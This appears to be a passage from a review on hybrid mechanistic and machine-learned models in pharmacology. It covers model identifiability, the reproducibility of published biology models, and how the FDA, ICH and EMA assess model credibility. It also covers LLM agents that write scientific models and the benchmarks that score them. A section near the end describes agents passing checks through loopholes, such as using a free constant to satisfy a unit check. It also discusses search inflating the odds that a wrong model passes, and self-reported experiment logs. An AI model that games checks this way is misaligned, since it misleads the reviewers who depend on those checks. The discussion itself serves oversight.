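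in which $x_1$ raises $y$, as food raises glucose, and $x_2$ lowers it, as insulin does. In their data, $x_2$ is always almost exactly $1.5x_1$. The combined effect $x_1 - x_2$ is then about $-0.5x_1$. But $-2x_1 + x_2$ is also about $-0.5x_1$. A model that learned this second version would predict the data just as well while having both effects backwards, and its advice would be to take insulin for low glucose. The half-life example had two terms that depended on the same concentration, and here two inputs carry nearly the same information. More data of the same kind wouldn't help in either case.

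The test on real data used 143 exercise sessions by 78 people, selected from a study of exercise in adults with type 1 diabetes. Each model received four hours of data on glucose, insulin, food, heart rate and step counts, and had to predict glucose for the 30 minutes after exercise. The comparison included the full UVA/Padova simulator, five purely learned models and three hybrids of increasing flexibility. The least flexible hybrid kept a simplified version of the simulator's equations and let a network vary their parameters. The second added a learned correction. The third kept only the list of which variables affect which, and learned all the equations.

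The researchers also tested how well each model ranked the effects of different inputs. They changed the inputs after a session in three ways, for example by adding 0, 50 or 100 grams of carbohydrate, and checked which change the model predicted would give the highest average glucose. The correct answer is known from physiology without an experiment, and guessing would be wrong 67 per cent of the time.

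The hybrids generally predicted glucose better than either the simulator or the purely learned models. But they did worse on the ranking test as they became more flexible, and most of the hybrid and purely learned models were statistically no better than guessing. The third hybrid still had the simulator's map of causes, but that map shows only that food affects glucose, not whether food raises or lowers it.

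Zou and colleagues then put the known rankings into the training objective:

$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{prediction}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{ranking}},$$

where $L_{\text{ranking}}$ penalises a model for choosing the wrong treatment from a set of three. As $\alpha$ increased, ranking errors fell in all the hybrid and purely learned models, and fastest in the hybrids. The hybrids' predictions stayed about as accurate over a wide range of $\alpha$, while those of the purely learned models were more sensitive to it. The best hybrids made fewer ranking errors than the simulator, which lacks some of the processes that matter in exercise.

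Some of the improvement is to be expected, because the main test used the same kinds of question as the training. In a harder test, the models were trained on food and insulin separately and then tested on combinations, such as 45 grams of carbohydrate with 2.25, 3 or 4.5 units of insulin. Most models still improved at moderate values of $\alpha$. The most flexible hybrid also did better with the ranking penalty than without it when up to a fifth of the training rankings were wrong.

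A model that ranks treatments correctly can still be too inaccurate for choosing a dose. A model in which five units of insulin lower glucose slightly and a model in which they lower it dangerously would both pass, since both put the treatments in the right order. The participants never received the alternative treatments, so the study has no measurements of how large those effects would have been. The ranking penalty also works only where researchers already know the correct order. For a new drug, or a process they are trying to discover, they would need an experiment that varies one input while holding the other constant.

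### Rebuilding published models

The case for hybrids assumes that at least their mechanistic part is easy for an outsider to check. Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*, tested this on 455 published models of biological processes. All were ordinary differential equations with no randomness, so the same equations and numbers should give the same curves on any computer. The team, which curates the public database BioModels, rebuilt each model and ran it in different software from the original. A model passed if it reproduced at least one of the main simulation figures in its paper.

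Only 233 of the models, or 51 per cent, passed using what the paper or submitted file contained. The curators got another 40 to work by correcting mistakes, such as a plus sign that should have been a minus or a value of 0.01 that should have been 0.001. They tried to contact authors about 90 models, received replies about 27, and got 13 of those to work. The remaining 169, or 37 per cent, never worked. The curators identified a reason for 99 of these, most often missing parameter values or starting concentrations, but couldn't tell what was wrong with the other 70.

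The sample wasn't random, and the curators may have made their own mistakes. Tiwari and colleagues think the true failure rate is probably higher, since models that looked hopeless were less likely to enter the study. Models that the original researchers had submitted in a standard computer-readable format did little better, and 37 of 66 passed directly. Checking one model took about a week on average. *Making PBPK models more reproducible in practice* (2024) reports a higher failure rate, more than 95 per cent of over 1,200 models, but the figure comes from a personal communication and is hard to assess.

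Better file formats and repair work have improved matters. Smith, Malik-Sheriff and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository*, ran the database's 1,055 curated differential-equation models on up to five simulators. After many corrections to the files and the simulators, 932 models, or 88 per cent, gave the same results on at least two. This agreement is verification in the strict sense, because it shows that different programs read the equations in the same way. It doesn't show that the models match the biology or even the original papers, since for more than half of the models the team had to write a generic simulation that corresponds to no published figure.

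Most of the known failures came from how people published the equations, and an outsider could often find the errors. A missing parameter is obvious, and a curator who knows some biochemistry can spot a production term with the wrong sign. But nobody could spot a wrong sign among a neural network's weights by reading them.

To check a hybrid, an outsider needs everything that a mechanistic model requires, plus the trained network. Tiwari's team typed in 389 of the 455 models by hand, which was possible because a paper can print a full set of equations and parameter values. Describing a network's layers doesn't replace releasing its weights, because retraining from a new starting point may give a different $k$ and $f$ that fit equally well. Researchers in this field don't routinely release what an outsider would need. The evidence table compiled by Xu and colleagues lists no code for 14 of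 its 17 studies.

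## How medicines regulators judge mechanistic, learned and hybrid models

Medicines regulators can demand more than the curators who rebuilt published models, who had to work with whatever the researchers had released. If a drug company uses a model to justify a dose, regulators can withhold approval until they have seen the data and the code. Regulators reviewed mechanistic models long before learned ones became common, and their rules are a working example of how outsiders can oversee claims by people with a stake in the answer.

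### Risk first, then evidence

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for using verification and validation to assess computer models of medical devices. Engineers wrote it for physics-based models, such as a simulation of the stresses in an implant, but its central idea, that the evidence a model needs depends on its intended use, applies to any model.

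The developer first states the question of interest and the context of use, which is the model's role in answering that question. The developer then rates model influence, which is how much the answer rests on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong answer could do. Together these ratings give the model risk, and a riskier use calls for stricter tests.

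The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) borrowed this scheme for its draft guidance on AI, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), and illustrated it with two invented cases. In one, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so participants in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants from their lab values and other baseline data, and to send them home. The model is the only basis for that choice, so its influence is high. Someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment, so the consequence of a wrong decision is also high, and so is the model risk.

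In the other case, an AI system uses images to check how full each vial of Drug B is. A wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch before releasing it. That lowers the system's influence, so the FDA rates the model risk as medium.

If the manufacturer stopped measuring samples, the same system would become high-risk, even with no change to its software. The rating depends on how the model is used, not on whether it contains mechanistic equations.

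### The FDA's seven steps for AI

The first three steps of the FDA's framework are to state the question, state the context of use and rate the risk. In the fourth, the company plans how to establish that the model is credible, preferably in discussion with the agency. It then carries out the plan, reports the results and any departures from the plan, and judges whether the model is adequate for its context of use, though the FDA can disagree.

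For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask that the plan describe the architecture, inputs and parameters, the reason for choosing this kind of model, the origin of the training data, and the precautions against overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that don't recur elsewhere). The company should test the finished model on data independent of the data used to build it, for example from a different clinical trial, and give a confidence interval for every performance figure. If people will work alongside the model, the test should measure how well they perform with it. For some low-risk models, the FDA may ask for very little of this.

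If the evidence falls short, the company can test more rigorously, add data, introduce safeguards or change the modelling approach. It can also use other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model. For Drug A, that might mean a blood test a few hours after the dose, before anyone goes home. The model's mistakes would then do less harm, even though the model would be no easier to understand. In oversight more generally, an outsider who can't verify a model may still be able to limit how much depends on it.

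The framework doesn't cover drug discovery, and its recommendations wouldn't be binding even in final form. It was still a draft in July 2026, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* listed it as awaiting completion. That month, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency had lost its commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official listed as a contact on the draft, said it was unclear who now led the agency-wide work. Some observers worry that the departures will delay clear guidance.

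### One guideline for every kind of model

A second document, guideline M15, covers mechanistic and learned models together. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators from many countries agree on common technical requirements. The ICH adopted it on 29 January 2026. The FDA issued it as final US guidance in June, titled *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published it as *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), and it took effect in the European Union on 23 July. The final version differs little from the earlier draft, according to *ICH adopts M15 guideline on model-informed drug development*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

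The ICH guideline M15 applies whenever a company uses modelling to inform decisions about developing a drug. Its list of methods includes population pharmacokinetics, quantitative systems pharmacology and machine learning, which companies may use "alone or in combination". Hybrid models therefore fall within its scope, although ICH gives them no category of their own.

The ratings also come from V&V 40, with small differences. When influence and consequence differ, ICH allows the more important of the two to determine the overall risk. A use like the vial inspection, which is medium-risk in the FDA's example, could then be rated high-risk. ICH also adds a rating called model impact, which measures how far the company's approach departs from what regulators normally expect for that question. Replacing a standard clinical study with a simulation would presumably rate high on impact, whether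 the simulation used compartments or a neural network.

Companies are also expected to supply much more than most journals require. Under EMA's M15 text, they should submit the data, relevant code and other electronic files behind their results, or have them available for review. For a hybrid, "other relevant electronic files" would reasonably include the network's trained weights, so a reviewer could rerun the model the company used. This access is for regulators and gives independent scientists no right to see the files.

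### Does a mechanism lower the burden of evidence?

Under both documents, two models with the same role in the same decision get the same risk rating, even if one is mechanistic and the other learned. However, a reviewer would expect different kinds of evidence for each. The hybrid column in the table is an inference from the two documents.

| Requirement | Mechanistic model | Learned model | Hybrid |
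|---|---|---|---|
| Typical weakness that ICH names | Knowledge gaps | Overfitting | Probably both |
| Structure and parameters agree with known biology (ICH) | Yes | Where relevant | Yes for the equations, unclear for the learned term |
| Within the FDA's AI draft | No, if nothing in it is AI | Yes | Yes, because of the learned term |
| Testing on independent data | ICH encourages it and may consider it essential | FDA expects it, in detail that depends on risk | As for a learned model |

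If a model has a mechanistic parameter, such as how fast the kidneys remove a drug, a reviewer can compare it with what physiologists know about kidneys. Agreement supports the model, and the company has to explain any disagreement. A network that maps doses directly to blood concentrations has no such parameter, so the company avoids that requirement but can't use that knowledge as support. ICH describes validation as comparing a model with prior knowledge as well as with data, so a well-supported mechanism may in practice reduce how much new data a company needs. Neither document guarantees this, and the size of any reduction would depend on the reviewers.

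The benefit also depends on whether the parameter represents the quantity it is named after. The two hybrids in the half-life example had different elimination rates $k$ but predicted the same blood concentrations, so both would pass any test on samples from similar patients, even independent ones. Either is adequate if the context of use is spacing doses for those patients, but not if it includes patients whose kidneys have failed.

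Neither text uses the word "identifiability". The nearest requirement, in EMA's M15 text, is that companies assess how strongly their results depend on parameters and assumptions, and consider alternatives to the key assumptions. A careful reviewer could use this to request several hybrids that fit equally well, along with their predictions for the new patients. But a company could also vary $k$ by 10 per cent in each direction, hold the learned term fixed, and report that the model is robust. This test would miss the ambiguity, which appears only when $k$ and the learned term change together.

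The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is preparing a guideline on mechanistic models. Its only guideline in this area so far covers physiologically based pharmacokinetic models, which represent individual organs (Eglovitch, 2025, *EMA proposes new guideline on model-informed drug development*). EMA wants a broader one because companies use mechanistic models frequently, and increasingly, at every stage of research and development (EMA web page, *Guideline on assessment and reporting of mechanistic models*). The description of the models covered is open-ended, so it could include hybrids. A consultation from February to May 2025 drew 172 comments from 10 stakeholders (Musuamba Tshinanu, slides, *Guideline on assessment and reporting of mechanistic models*). EMA and national regulators then held a two-day workshop in October, and EMA planned to use the discussions in writing the guideline.

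In January 2026, EMA and the FDA jointly published ten general principles for AI (EMA, *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*, 2026). European guidance is thus developing separately for mechanistic models and AI, while a hybrid belongs to both categories. M15 connects the two at a high level but, by design, leaves the technical standards to each modelling field. A company with a hybrid would have to work out with the regulator which standards apply to which part.

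### A diabetes simulator in place of animal trials

The UVA/Padova simulator, the mechanistic model of glucose and insulin from the last section, is a useful precedent because the FDA let it replace animal experiments. Its developers wanted to test artificial pancreases, which combine a glucose sensor, an insulin pump, and an algorithm, called the controller, that decides how much insulin to deliver. A bad controller could give a dangerous overdose, so researchers traditionally tested controllers on animals before trying them on people.

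On 18 January 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for those animal trials, according to a presentation by Cobelli (2022), one of the simulator's developers. The acceptance covered preclinical tests of insulin controllers, not approval of a finished product, and human trials still had to follow.

The simulator contained 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, whose metabolism was meant to vary about as much as that of real people with type 1 diabetes. It also simulated the errors of three commercial glucose sensors and how two insulin pumps deliver doses. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) gives the main supporting evidence, which is that the simulator adequately represented the rises and falls in glucose that researchers had observed in patients after meals.

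On 17 April 2008, the FDA allowed a human trial at the University of Virginia on the basis of simulation alone, and an ethics committee in Padova followed on 20 May. The University of Virginia reported that this cut development time from several years to six months. These accounts come from the developers and their university, who had reason to emphasise the success, but they are specific about the dates and how the simulation was used.

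The simulator had very high influence, in the language of V&V 40, which came ten years later, on the decision to begin a human trial. The trial was a further check, since clinicians could watch the controller working before patients relied on it at home. The simulator also only had to be good enough to replace animals, a much lower standard than predicting exactly how each patient will respond.

Cobelli also describes a procedure in which investigators could submit a controller for virtual trials at the Jaeb Center, a clinical research organisation with its own full copy of the simulator. The decisive test therefore didn't have to run on the designer's own computer. A practical advantage of accepting one shared simulator is that outsiders can examine it thoroughly once and then use it to test many controllers under the same conditions.

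### Adding a learned term to the simulator

The simulator leaves out some effects of exercise, so it is an obvious candidate for a learned correction. The FDA's 2008 acceptance probably would not extend automatically to such a hybrid, because it covered a particular model for a particular use, and the published evidence concerned meals. A hybrid for testing controllers during exercise would change both the model and its use.

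The FDA's AI draft doesn't directly cover an insulin pump controller, because the controller is a medical device and the draft is about drugs. The FDA refers device developers to separate guidance, but says the draft's recommendations may also be relevant to devices used with drugs. It advises companies to repeat parts of the credibility assessment when an AI model changes, depending on how much the change affects performance. For the simulator, this would mean testing the hybrid again before using it in place of animals.

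A learned correction could improve a simulator's glucose predictions and still let an unsafe controller pass testing. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 milligrams per decilitre, but the correction makes the simulated effect half as strong. A controller that gives four units would lower simulated glucose from 200 to a safe 120, but it would lower the patient's glucose from 200 to 40, which is dangerously low.

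Ordinary records may not reveal this error, because they seldom separate the effect of insulin from that of food. Zou and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their exercise study. A controller works by changing the insulin dose, so a simulator used to test it has to get the separate effect of insulin right.

A developer could limit the new work by making the correction exactly zero when there has been no recent exercise. The simulator would then behave as before in the conditions that the FDA had already considered, so the earlier evidence on meals would still apply. Only exercise would need new evidence, ideally from studies that varied insulin separately from food. "Recent" would have to cover many hours, because exercise can change the body's response to insulin for that long. A regulator might still want the whole simulator tested again, but the developer could show exactly which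 behaviour had changed. If the developer instead retrained a single network on meals and exercise together, there would be no guarantee that its response to meals had stayed the same.

### What the counts of AI submissions leave out

The FDA has plenty of experience with learned models, but its public totals don't separate out hybrids. The agency's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* reports over 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* reports that Fakhouri later gave a total of more than 800 since 2016.

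An "AI component" may have nothing to do with a mechanistic model. It could be a program that reads scans or sorts reports of side effects. The counting method can also miss hybrids. FDA researchers searched submissions up to 2021 for terms such as "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" and found 132 applications in 2021, according to RAPS's *FDA sees rapid uptick in drug and biologic submissions*. Such a search might miss a hybrid if the company called it a "universal differential equation" and used neither of those terms.

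These totals therefore don't show whether a regulator has ever relied on a hybrid or turned one down. They also don't show whether reviewers examined the learned term separately or treated the whole model as a familiar one with a small addition, which is the question that matters most for verifiability. The diabetes simulator doesn't help here, because the version accepted in 2008 was mechanistic.

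Published reviews could show whether regulators find hybrid models easier to verify than purely neural ones, if they described the models in enough detail. One recommendation from EMA's October workshop was to include more about modelling in the agency's public assessment reports, so that others could understand the evidence and how reviewers had considered it. For a hybrid, a useful report would give the context of use, the risk rating, the tests of the learned term, and any limits reviewers placed on the model's role.

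### The advantage of familiar equations

Reviewers may also trust a mechanistic model more than the evidence justifies because they recognise the equations. The rules give some protection against this. ICH lists knowledge gaps as a typical problem with mechanistic models and asks for key assumptions to be justified, and the risk rating does not depend on how respectable a model looks. But a reviewer who has seen hundreds of compartment models may not question the assumption that elimination is linear. In the tacrolimus simulation that assumption was wrong, and the mistake barely showed until the dose changed.

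The documents may slightly favour familiar models. An established method has accepted technical standards, so a company knows roughly what reviewers will want. If the model contains no AI, it also falls outside the FDA's AI draft, which contains detailed requests about training and independent test data. Under M15, regulators encourage external validation, and it can be essential in some cases. A purely mechanistic model could therefore reach a reviewer with less independent testing than a learned model used for the same decision, although reviewers can ask for more.

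A company that isn't sure how a drug leaves the body might represent the uncertainty with a learned term, as Loman and Baker did for the infection rate in their epidemic model. Reviewers would then make the extra requests about AI. If the company chose a standard formula instead, it could avoid those requests and report a narrower confidence interval, even if the formula was wrong. Reviewers could reduce this incentive by asking for the same test of every model with the same context of use and risk. For a dosing model, the company could be asked to make predictions for patients whose dose had changed, before it saw their new blood samples.

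## AI agents that write mechanistic models

In the hybrids so far, people chose the equations and training filled in what the equations left out. AI systems can now write the equations too. These systems are usually agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of network behind chatbots. An agent proposes a model as computer code, fits it to data, checks the errors and tries again. People can read the resulting model as a scientific claim, even if nobody understands the network that wrote it.

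The idea is older than LLMs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes BACON, a program that searched tables of numbers for ratios and products that stay constant. If $a$ is a planet's distance from the Sun as a multiple of Earth's, and $T$ is the length of its year in Earth years, a search of this kind finds that $T^2/a^3$ is about 1 for every planet. For Jupiter, it is $11.86^2/5.20^3 \approx 1.00$. BACON used only the numbers, whereas an LLM has also been trained on a large scientific literature and can propose a model from a description in words.

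*Teaching AI to build scientific models* (Macke, Gedon and Wahl, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, sets out a three-step programme for using AI to constrain, build and interpret scientific models. Building is the step in which the AI, rather than a scientist, makes the scientific claim.

### Propose, fit, inspect, revise

*Automatically Learning Hybrid Digital Twins of Dynamical Systems* (Holt, Liu and van der Schaar, 2024) describes HDTwinGen, an early system in which AI agents write mechanistic models. The user describes in words the system to be modelled, supplies data, and chooses a wholly mechanistic or hybrid model. An LLM agent then writes the model as a Python program with a separate equation for each variable. In the hybrid version, it can add a neural network to an equation to fit whatever that equation misses. Ordinary optimisation software fits the parameters to training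 data and measures the error for each variable on separate validation data. A second LLM agent compares the best models so far and suggests changes, such as removing a parameter or adding a nonlinear term. After a set number of rounds, HDTwinGen returns the model with the lowest validation error.

On simulated tumours treated with chemotherapy and radiotherapy, the LLM's initial model had a mean squared error of 5,810. Fitting its parameters reduced this to 6.08, and the full loop of revisions reduced it to 0.13. HDTwinGen had the lowest average error on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, a simulated COVID-19 epidemic, a purely learned transformer had an error of 0.31, compared with 1.72 for HDTwinGen.

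Holt and colleagues also tested a version of the tumour problem in which the test conditions lay outside the range of the training data:

| Model | Error, familiar conditions | Error, unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| HDTwinGen (hybrid) | 0.009 | 0.085 |
| Equations found by sparse regression | 0.30 | 5.9 |
| Neural differential equation | 0.012 | 1.75 |
| Transformer | 0.026 | 11,900 |

The hybrid's error rose about tenfold, while the transformer's rose more than 400,000-fold. HDTwinGen's results varied a lot between runs, but not nearly enough to explain that difference.

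It is harder to tell how much the LLM discovered and how much it remembered. The tumour data came from a published model that many other papers had used, so the equations may have been in the LLM's training data. HDTwinGen also did better when the prompt described the variables in words. *LLM-AutoSciLab (2026)* treats recall of textbook systems as a key concern, and one of its benchmarks makes recall harder by hiding which variables matter and providing no data until the agent chooses an experiment. SRHarness, a formula-finding system from Tsinghua University, recovered 93.69 per cent of formulas in a standard test and 72.97 per cent in an anonymised one, according to *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The gap may reflect recall, though the two figures may come from different underlying LLMs. A remembered equation can be correct, but success with remembered equations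 is a poor guide to how an agent will do on a system that nobody has modelled.

### A weighted set of simulators

HDTwinGen returns a single winner. Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, a project that also included Macke and Gedon, built a system called ModelSMC that returns a set of models with a weight for each. It treats the choice of model as a problem in probability:

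$$p(m \mid x) \propto p(x \mid m)\,p(m),$$

where $m$ is a simulator program and $x$ is the data. The term $p(x \mid m)$ is the likelihood, or how probable the data would be if the program were right, averaged over plausible values of its parameters. The term $p(m)$ is how readily the LLM writes that program before it has seen how well anything fits.

Averaging over parameter values penalises models that need finely tuned parameters. Suppose program A gives a measurement a probability of 0.2 for half of the plausible parameter values and zero for the rest. Program B gives it a probability of 1 for 1 per cent of the values and zero for the rest. A averages 0.1 and B averages 0.01, so A gets ten times the weight, although B's best fit is better.

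In each round, ModelSMC weights every program by its likelihood. When a few programs hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the weakest. It leaves some programs unchanged and asks the LLM to revise the others, using their earlier versions and feedback on their performance. Wahl and colleagues report that ModelSMC found accurate models with interpretable mechanisms on real data from neuroscience and pharmacology.

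They also prove that the weights approach the correct probabilities as the number of candidates grows. The proof assumes that the LLM can write every model that deserves some weight and that the software computes each likelihood exactly. In practice the software estimates the likelihoods, so the theorem describes an idealised version of the system.

### Judging the model without trusting its author

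Suppose an agent studies a patient's blood samples and proposes

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -kC - \frac{VC}{K + C}$$

for the concentration $C$ of a drug. A pharmacologist can examine this without knowing anything about the agent. The units match if $k$ is a rate per hour, $V$ a concentration per hour and $K$ a concentration. With positive constants, neither term can add drug to the blood, and both vanish when there is none. The second term levels off at high concentrations, like the liver's contribution in the earlier example. A laboratory could look for the enzyme responsible and measure $K$ directly. The equation also implies that doubling the dose more than doubles the patient's exposure, which a clinic could test.

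The pharmacologist can reject the equation if it fails any of these checks, however capable the agent is, and the agent's reasons for proposing it matter much less if it passes them all. This argument for overseeing an AI system's output rather than the system itself is attractive because nobody can tell from an LLM's weights why it proposed a particular term.

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how AI-written mechanisms perform under such checks. Its 26 research problems, developed with domain scientists, cover neuroscience, astrophysics, geophysics and other fields. For each problem, an agent received puzzling observations, a simulator or similar environment to experiment in, and four hours with one high-end processor. It had to submit a written mechanism, a program implementing that mechanism and a log of its experiments.

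Geng and colleagues scored each submission on how well it predicted held-out data and on insight, meaning the share of 306 expert-written questions that the mechanism could help answer. One topic, for a problem about an Antarctic ice shelf, was why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched. They also tested whether the mechanism satisfied constraints that any scientist in the field would take for granted.

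| Source of the mechanism | Prediction (%) | Insight (%) | Problems with a failed constraint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4 | 42.4 | 15 of 26 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 47.4 | 29.4 | 10 of 26 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 41.9 | 25.9 | 17 of 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 16 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8 | 69.7 | 0 of 26 |

The strongest agents predicted almost as well as the human solutions but broke a basic constraint on 10 to 15 of the 26 problems, which could not have been detected from prediction scores. Prediction scores also did not distinguish Fable 5.1 from Astra, although the two differed by 13 points on insight. The insight comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the experts drew many of the questions from what human scientists had already found, and those scientists had far longer than four hours.

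The constraint failures support the argument for oversight, since a reviewer could find them in the submission itself. However, the reviewers were two LLMs, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol, and a problem counted as failed if either objected. Both were also among the seven models tested, so each helped to judge its own submissions. People reading the results have to trust the agents that checked the mechanism instead of the agent that wrote it.

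### What a proof checker can settle

Oversight of the product works best in mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on whether a mathematician or an LLM wrote the proof. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, and the checker could in principle contain a bug, but these are much smaller worries than a possible gap in a 200-page argument. Computer-assisted proofs that start from a PINN's solution have the same advantage.

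Software can similarly check the drug equation's units, prove that the concentration never becomes negative, and confirm that the solver is accurate. It cannot work out from the equation how fast this patient's liver breaks down the drug, because that is a fact about the patient. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* draws the same line between mathematical claims, which people establish by proof, and empirical ones, which need physical experiments.

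Researchers can build something like a checker for an empirical law only by inventing the world that the law describes. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds? (2026)* does this with synthetic universes whose laws the experimenters know. Software converts an agent's proposed law to a standard form, so that two ways of writing the same formula count as one, and compares it with the true law. Each trial then falls into one of four groups:

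| | Mechanism recovered | Mechanism missed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions pass | Verified recovery | Predictive alternative |
| Predictions fail | Unstable recovery | Failed discovery |

A scientist studying a real tumour can see only whether a model's predictions pass the tests, so they can't tell whether the model has recovered the true mechanism or uses a different mechanism that also predicts well.

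### Right law, wrong mechanism

That confusion is common. MechBench, another benchmark from Tsinghua University, tests separately whether an agent finds the formula that describes some observations and whether it finds the hidden mechanism that produced them. Kepler, for example, described how planets move, and Newton explained the motion by gravity. On the benchmark's core problems, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, recovered 35.00 per cent of the laws but only 13.75 per cent of the mechanisms, according to 机器之心. So at least three-fifths of the time that the agent found the correct law, it had the wrong mechanism. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms (2026)* cautions that controlled synthetic settings are simpler than real observations.

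ModelSMC's formula shows why more data of the same kind may not help. If two programs give the data the same probability $p(x \mid m)$, their relative weight depends only on how likely the LLM is to write each one. An LLM trained on textbooks will presumably write the textbook mechanism more often. The difference in weight would then look like evidence from the experiment, even though it reflects what was common in the training text.

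One proposed response is to report every adequate model instead of only the best one. ModelSMC takes a step towards this by producing a weighted set of models. If the set contained one model in which the kidneys clear the drug and another in which the liver does, a doctor would at least know that the data hadn't settled which organ was responsible. But the set can contain only models the LLM generated, and small differences in fit can make the weights very unequal. A model that makes each of 100 independent measurements 10 per cent more probable than its rival does will get almost 14,000 times the weight ($1.1^{100}$). If the measurements are not independent, much of the resulting confidence in that model is unjustified.

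A set of rival models is most useful for choosing the next experiment. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Adam, a robot scientist that worked on yeast genetics in the 2000s, stored competing hypotheses in logical form, picked experiments for which they gave different predictions, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis. *Model Discovery Agent (2026)* combines an LLM with a statistical method for choosing informative experiments, and scores the resulting models on how well they forecast the results of interventions the agent has not seen. For the two drug models, the obvious experiment is the urine test from the half-life example.

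### Searching until something passes

An agent can try far more models than a person, which makes it more likely that at least one wrong model will pass a test by luck. Suppose a wrong model has a 1 per cent chance of passing. The test has a 99 per cent chance of catching a single wrong model proposed by a scientist, but if an agent tries 1,000 wrong models, about ten will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99.99 per cent if the attempts are independent. Revised models tend to resemble one another, so the actual chance is lower, but it still rises with the number of models tried.

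A proof checker doesn't have this weakness. If its rules are sound and its code is correct, it will never accept a false proof, no matter how many attempts the AI makes. This is a large part of why AI search is so productive in mathematics, and why the same strategy needs more care in pharmacology or climate science.

Choosing the model with the best score causes a milder version of the same problem. If 1,000 models all have a true error of 1.00, and their measured errors vary independently by about 0.1 because the validation data are limited, the best of them will appear to have an error of about 0.68. HDTwinGen chooses its final model by validation error, so that figure understates the chosen model's true error. Holt and colleagues avoided this bias by reporting errors on a third dataset that had played no part in the choice.

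An agent can also pass a check by exploiting how it works, whether or not the agent intends to cheat. A unit check can be passed this way because a free constant can have whatever units the equation needs. For example, an agent can add the term $cS^{1.7}$ to a river model and give $c$ the units that make the term match the rest of the equation. A balance check can be exploited too. One of HydroTuring's deliberately defective river models passed it by computing storage as the remainder. Search makes an agent more likely to find such loopholes because it keeps whatever scores well.

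Agents in EurekaBench were told that another scientist would judge their insights as well as their predictions. Geng and colleagues found that the agents still treated the task as optimising predictions, and often failed to run experiments that would have reduced their uncertainty about the mechanism.

The standard defence is to withhold some experimental results from the agent until it has committed to one model, then test that model on them once. With the 1 per cent test above, a wrong model then has a 1 per cent chance of passing, however many others the agent discarded. The protection disappears if the agent sees its score and tries again. An LLM may also have seen the withheld results during training. Geng and colleagues blocked access to the papers behind their problems, but acknowledge that this doesn't rule out earlier exposure.

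Preregistered predictions test a model on data the agent can't have seen, because the experiment hasn't happened yet. The researchers publish the model's code, its predictions and the size of error that would count as failure, and only then collect the data. For a drug equation, they might predict each patient's exposure to the drug after a doubled dose, and count an error above 15 per cent as failure. The rival models should predict different exposures, because otherwise a correct prediction won't help to choose between them.

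Reviewers also need to know how many models the agent tried, which the submitted equation doesn't show. In ModelSMC, this is easy to count because ordinary code runs the outer loop and can record every program the LLM writes. In EurekaBench, the agent submits its own experiment log. Relying on such a log means trusting the agent, which the approach was meant to avoid, so software outside the agent's control should keep the record.

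### Cheap models and expensive checks

In EurekaBench, GPT 6 Astra cost about $25 per problem and had at most four hours for each. The curators who rebuilt published biology models spent about a week on each one. At that rate, one curator would need roughly 20 years to rebuild 1,000 models, a number an agent could produce quickly for about $25,000.

The comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because the curators typed most of the equations in by hand and had to track down missing values, while an agent submits code that already runs. But running the code is the easy part of the review. ModelSMC can produce simulators hundreds of lines long that are not easy to understand as a whole, even though every line is readable. A reviewer might check each of 300 lines and still miss that two of them together let water disappear in cold weather. EurekaBench agents may also submit up to a gigabyte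 of supporting material, which no human reviewer will read in full.

Automated tests and AI reviewers can reduce the work of reviewing these models, and a reviewer can reasonably demand a simpler model when one predicts nearly as well. HDTwinGen, for example, lets a user ask for a purely mechanistic model. Its hybrid models add a neural network's output to the readable equation, so the equation is only part of the model, and its parameters may be unidentifiable even when the model fits well, as in the drug models with a learned term.

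Laboratory work is harder to speed up. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik et al. (2026) note that computers can often verify a candidate in mathematics or program search immediately and at negligible cost, whereas each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. They propose that scientists keep choosing which experiments to run, while AI maintains a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. That would help with the problem of hidden searches, but it wouldn't make the experiments themselves faster.

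Few experiments are available, so somebody has to decide which models to test. A correct model can still waste a year of laboratory time if nobody needs the answer. The physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to look for uses of his calculation methods in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections it found were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts in those fields helped to steer the work (Schwartz 2026, *Claude-shaped science*).

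### Guaranteed Safe AI

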